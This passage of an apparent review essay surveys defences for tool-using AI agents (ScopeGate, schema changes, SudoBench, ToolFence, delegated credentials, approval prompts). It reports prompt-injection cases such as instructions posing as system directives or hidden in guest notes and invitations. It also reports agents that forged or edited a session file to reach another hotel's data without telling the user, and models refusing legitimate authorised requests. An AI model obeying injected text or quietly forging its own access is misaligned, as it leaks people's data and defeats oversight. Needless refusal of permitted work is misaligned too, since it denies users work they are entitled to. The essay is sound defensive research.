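ScopeGate, the proposed repair, works this way. It sits between the model and the tools, and the operator writes its policy without using any model output. A call must pass four checks:

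- the policy lists the tool;
- each restricted argument has an allowed value;
- any payment is a real number between zero and a set ceiling;
- where the policy requires it, the trusted part of the program has supplied a key that prevents the same action from running twice.

ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in its own code.

ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had run. It also blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get round it with tricks such as altered spellings and values of the wrong type. These tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number" because that value passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. In another test, a model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Three models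 that tried to make an unauthorised payout in all 10 of their trials also failed every time.

ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but that sample is too small to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work. The published procedure checks arguments against a list of allowed values without looking up who the user is. This works for a merchant with one payout account, but a service with many customers would have to load a different list for each.

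### Taking the hotel out of the request

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied a service of that kind, a property-management system in which many hotels share one database. The company that runs it employs three of the four researchers. They compare two definitions of a tool for listing reservations:

- before: `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`
- after: `get_reservations(limit)`

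With the first definition, the planner supplies the hotel, and the server checks that the user is allowed to see it. With the second, trusted code takes the hotel from the session. Over MCP, `hotel_id` no longer appears in the tool's schema, and the server rejects any call that still includes it. An attacker who completely controls the planner can request more reservations but has no way to request another hotel's. OpenSSH's developers made the same kind of fix when they stopped the unprivileged process from sending the user name a second time.

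Baig and colleagues tested the change in 373 trials with eight model configurations. Each agent worked for a user who could access three hotels but was working in one. A third version of the tool kept the hotel argument and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. In one group of trials, the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures from a second hotel.

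| Version of the tool | Trials | Agent seen trying to read another hotel's data | Agent obtained it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotel argument, checked by the server | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Hotel argument and standing instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The server granted all 26 attempts in the first row because its code serves any hotel the user can access. The user had access to the second hotel and had asked for its figures, so these attempts do not meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. They count as leaks only under the experiment's rule that each session concerns one hotel. A regional manager who really was preparing a comparison would see a refusal as a fault.

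The trials with injected instructions provide stronger evidence. Some of these instructions were disguised as a system directive, and others were hidden in a guest's note. When the tool had a hotel argument and no standing instruction, agents obtained another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials. With the other two versions, they did so in none of 108 trials.

### Where the hotel's identity comes from

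None of the 12 leaks in the second row of the table came through the tool. The test system kept each session's hotel in an ordinary file, and some agents had a command line that let them write files. Five agents created a new file naming the other hotel, and seven edited the file they had been given. None told the user. Baig and colleagues at first looked only for unfamiliar files, so they found five of the 12 cases.

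The session file could be forged. Removing an argument from a tool call protects the data only if the planner cannot change the value that replaces it. The production system uses a signed credential instead, and its server refused all seven requests the researchers sent with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials.

The production system also differs from the experiment in that its credential lists every hotel the user may access, and the database filter admits any hotel on the list. The filter blocks access to other customers' hotels but does not limit a regional manager's agent to the hotel the manager is working on. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their formal goal covers only the user's full set of hotels. If a tool needs one hotel from that set, they suggest an approach that gives part of the decision back to the planner. An earlier tool returns the permitted hotels, the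 planner chooses one, and the server checks the choice.

The filter must also apply to every table a query uses. In this database, a reservation at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. For one such link between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's records. A query that filtered only the reservations could therefore return another hotel's guest details, even though the planner never named that hotel.

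Filtering by a list of hotels can be slow. When the list grew from 10 hotels to 15, the median time for a test query rose from about one second to ten. The researchers attribute most of the increase to a missing database index.

### Asking the model to refuse

Baig and colleagues also claim that a deputy of this kind "admits no reasoning-based remedy". They argue that an instruction to refuse must compete with the attacker's text in the same channel. Testing can show that failures are rare but cannot rule them out.

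Their own experiment shows that an instruction can help a great deal. Claude retrieved the second hotel's figures in all 18 comparison trials without it and in none of the 18 with it. The other 15 trials with the instruction used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the comparison even without it, so those trials are weak evidence of its effect. The older GPT and Gemini configurations, which had obeyed every injected instruction posing as a system directive, were not tested with the standing instruction. Even for the models that were, no failures in 33 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The claim is too strong if "remedy" means a useful reduction in risk, though it is reasonable if the word means a guarantee.

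*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested whether ten models could apply permissions when given them. Its confused deputy test has 45 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the user has permission in only one. To pass, a model must act in that one and refuse in the other. When the models received no information about permissions, the two scenarios looked identical, so a low score was inevitable, and the average pass rate was 4.9%. When the prompt listed the user's permissions, the models had the information they needed, but the rate rose to only 51.8%.

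The benchmark also has two groups of scenarios about instructions in documents. Across all three groups, models given both the user's permissions and each document's source refused 86% of unauthorised requests. They completed only 63% of authorised ones, sometimes declining because the data seemed sensitive. An executor can block the remaining unauthorised calls, but it cannot carry out a permitted action that the planner never requests.

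Siu and colleagues also put false permissions or source labels inside documents. Models followed them in 25 of 300 runs, which supports the argument about a shared channel, although six of the ten models never did. The researchers also examined four OpenClaw-related programs for running agents, and none gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. In practice, models often have to make these decisions with less information than the benchmark provided.

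Models can also retrieve too much data when there is no attacker. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that all of them retrieved more private data than the user's request required. Its remedy has a model justify each call by reference to the request, and filters out unjustified calls before they run. This reduced the excess and can help in ordinary use, but a model writes the justifications, so the filter cannot replace a check that an attacker's text has no way to influence.

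### Recipients and payees

Removing an argument works when trusted code already knows the right value, such as which customer has logged in. It usually does not know whom an email should go to or which supplier a payment is for, so the planner has to find that value in the user's request or in something it reads. Checking the user's rights may not help, since someone with permission to pay any supplier also has permission to pay an attacker. A bank could limit the planner to a list of saved payees, but the agent could not pay a new supplier until someone added it.

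*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where the value in a tool call came from. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. A message from another source tells the agent to use a different account. The tool and the amount stay the same, so a check on those alone would approve the payment. ToolFence records that the recipient must come from the bill and blocks the call if the recipient comes from anywhere else.

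Before the agent starts work, a separate model writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' definitions. Like CaMeL's planner, it never reads untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules. With one model, Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 21.2% to zero, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 2.0 percentage points. On the tasks that Li and colleagues timed, agents took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without protection, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

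If the agent needs an action that ToolFence's original rules left out, another isolated model decides whether to allow it. This lets the agent finish tasks that nobody could fully plan in advance, but a wrong approval would give it authority the user never intended. Like Randori, ToolFence cannot detect that an attacker has changed the payment details in the file the user named.

### Where to put the check

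In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on controlling agents that use tools and pass work to one another. They argue that ordinary code outside the model should check every call, and use an example to show why that code's position matters. In it, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address.

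A check at the email service can detect that the credential is valid and the recipient is external. Without more information, it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check built around the email tool can also detect the recipient, but it cannot detect that an invitation prompted the message. The software that coordinates the agents has access to both facts, but another agent may call the email tool without going through that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places, which means more code to write and more policies to keep consistent.

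By one estimate, a detailed check could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a single session may contain hundreds of calls. At 100 milliseconds each, 100 checks would add ten seconds. Running simpler checks on low-risk calls would save time, but an attacker could then try to make a harmful call look low-risk.

### Credentials for a chain of agents

An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which then calls the tool. The service receiving the call may authenticate the second agent but have no record of which user it is working for or what that user allowed. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is permitted only to read invoices but passes a hidden payment instruction to a finance agent. If the request does not include the read-only limit, the finance agent can make the payment with its own valid credential.

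Issuing a narrower credential for each step would keep the limit in force throughout the chain of calls. Some tokens, such as Biscuits, let each holder add restrictions but never remove them. According to the review, however, when one agent calls another in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the permissions come from the first agent's assigned role and are not narrowed to what the user delegated.

In the review's example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A coordinating agent gives the job to a booking agent, which finds a flight for $847 and calls the payment tool. The booking agent has authority to buy one flight to Tokyo on that date, for at most $1,500. Before charging the card, the executor should check the amount, the destination and whose card it is. If the user cancels the task, the authority to pay should end.

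Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to do all of this. A payment service can identify the booking agent and may be able to enforce a spending limit. But the credential does not carry the user's delegation through both agents, and there is no standard way to withdraw that delegation partway through the task.

The user also never mentioned $1,500. Something has to turn an ordinary request into exact limits, and if the planner does this, an attacker who influences the planner can influence the limits too. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve the proposed limits or using prepared templates for common tasks. Templates are easier to check but do not fit unusual requests. Even a correct limit of $1,500 would allow a $1,400 payment for a flight that costs $847.

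Narrow credentials are harder to use across several organisations, which must agree on what each restriction means and how to cancel it. The companies that run the tools have to build the checks, but much of the benefit goes to the organisations that send the agents. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the slow adoption of email authentication.

### Asking the user

When no rule can identify the right recipient, the executor can ask the user before it acts. Surapani and colleagues recommend this for payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Low-risk reads could proceed without asking, under narrow credentials and with logging.

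They argue that a prompt reading only "Allow this action?" repeats the confused deputy problem, because users cannot see what authority they are lending. The prompt should show the operation, its arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The user should be able to approve the action once, change its arguments, narrow its scope or refuse it.

As with ssh-agent, users give frequent prompts little scrutiny. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that people may also give lasting approval just to stop the interruptions. Nobody has established how many prompts are too many.

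Users may also miss a wrong value in a detailed prompt, since few people know a supplier's account number by heart. They would be more likely to notice the attack if the prompt also showed that the number came from an email and did not match the bill.
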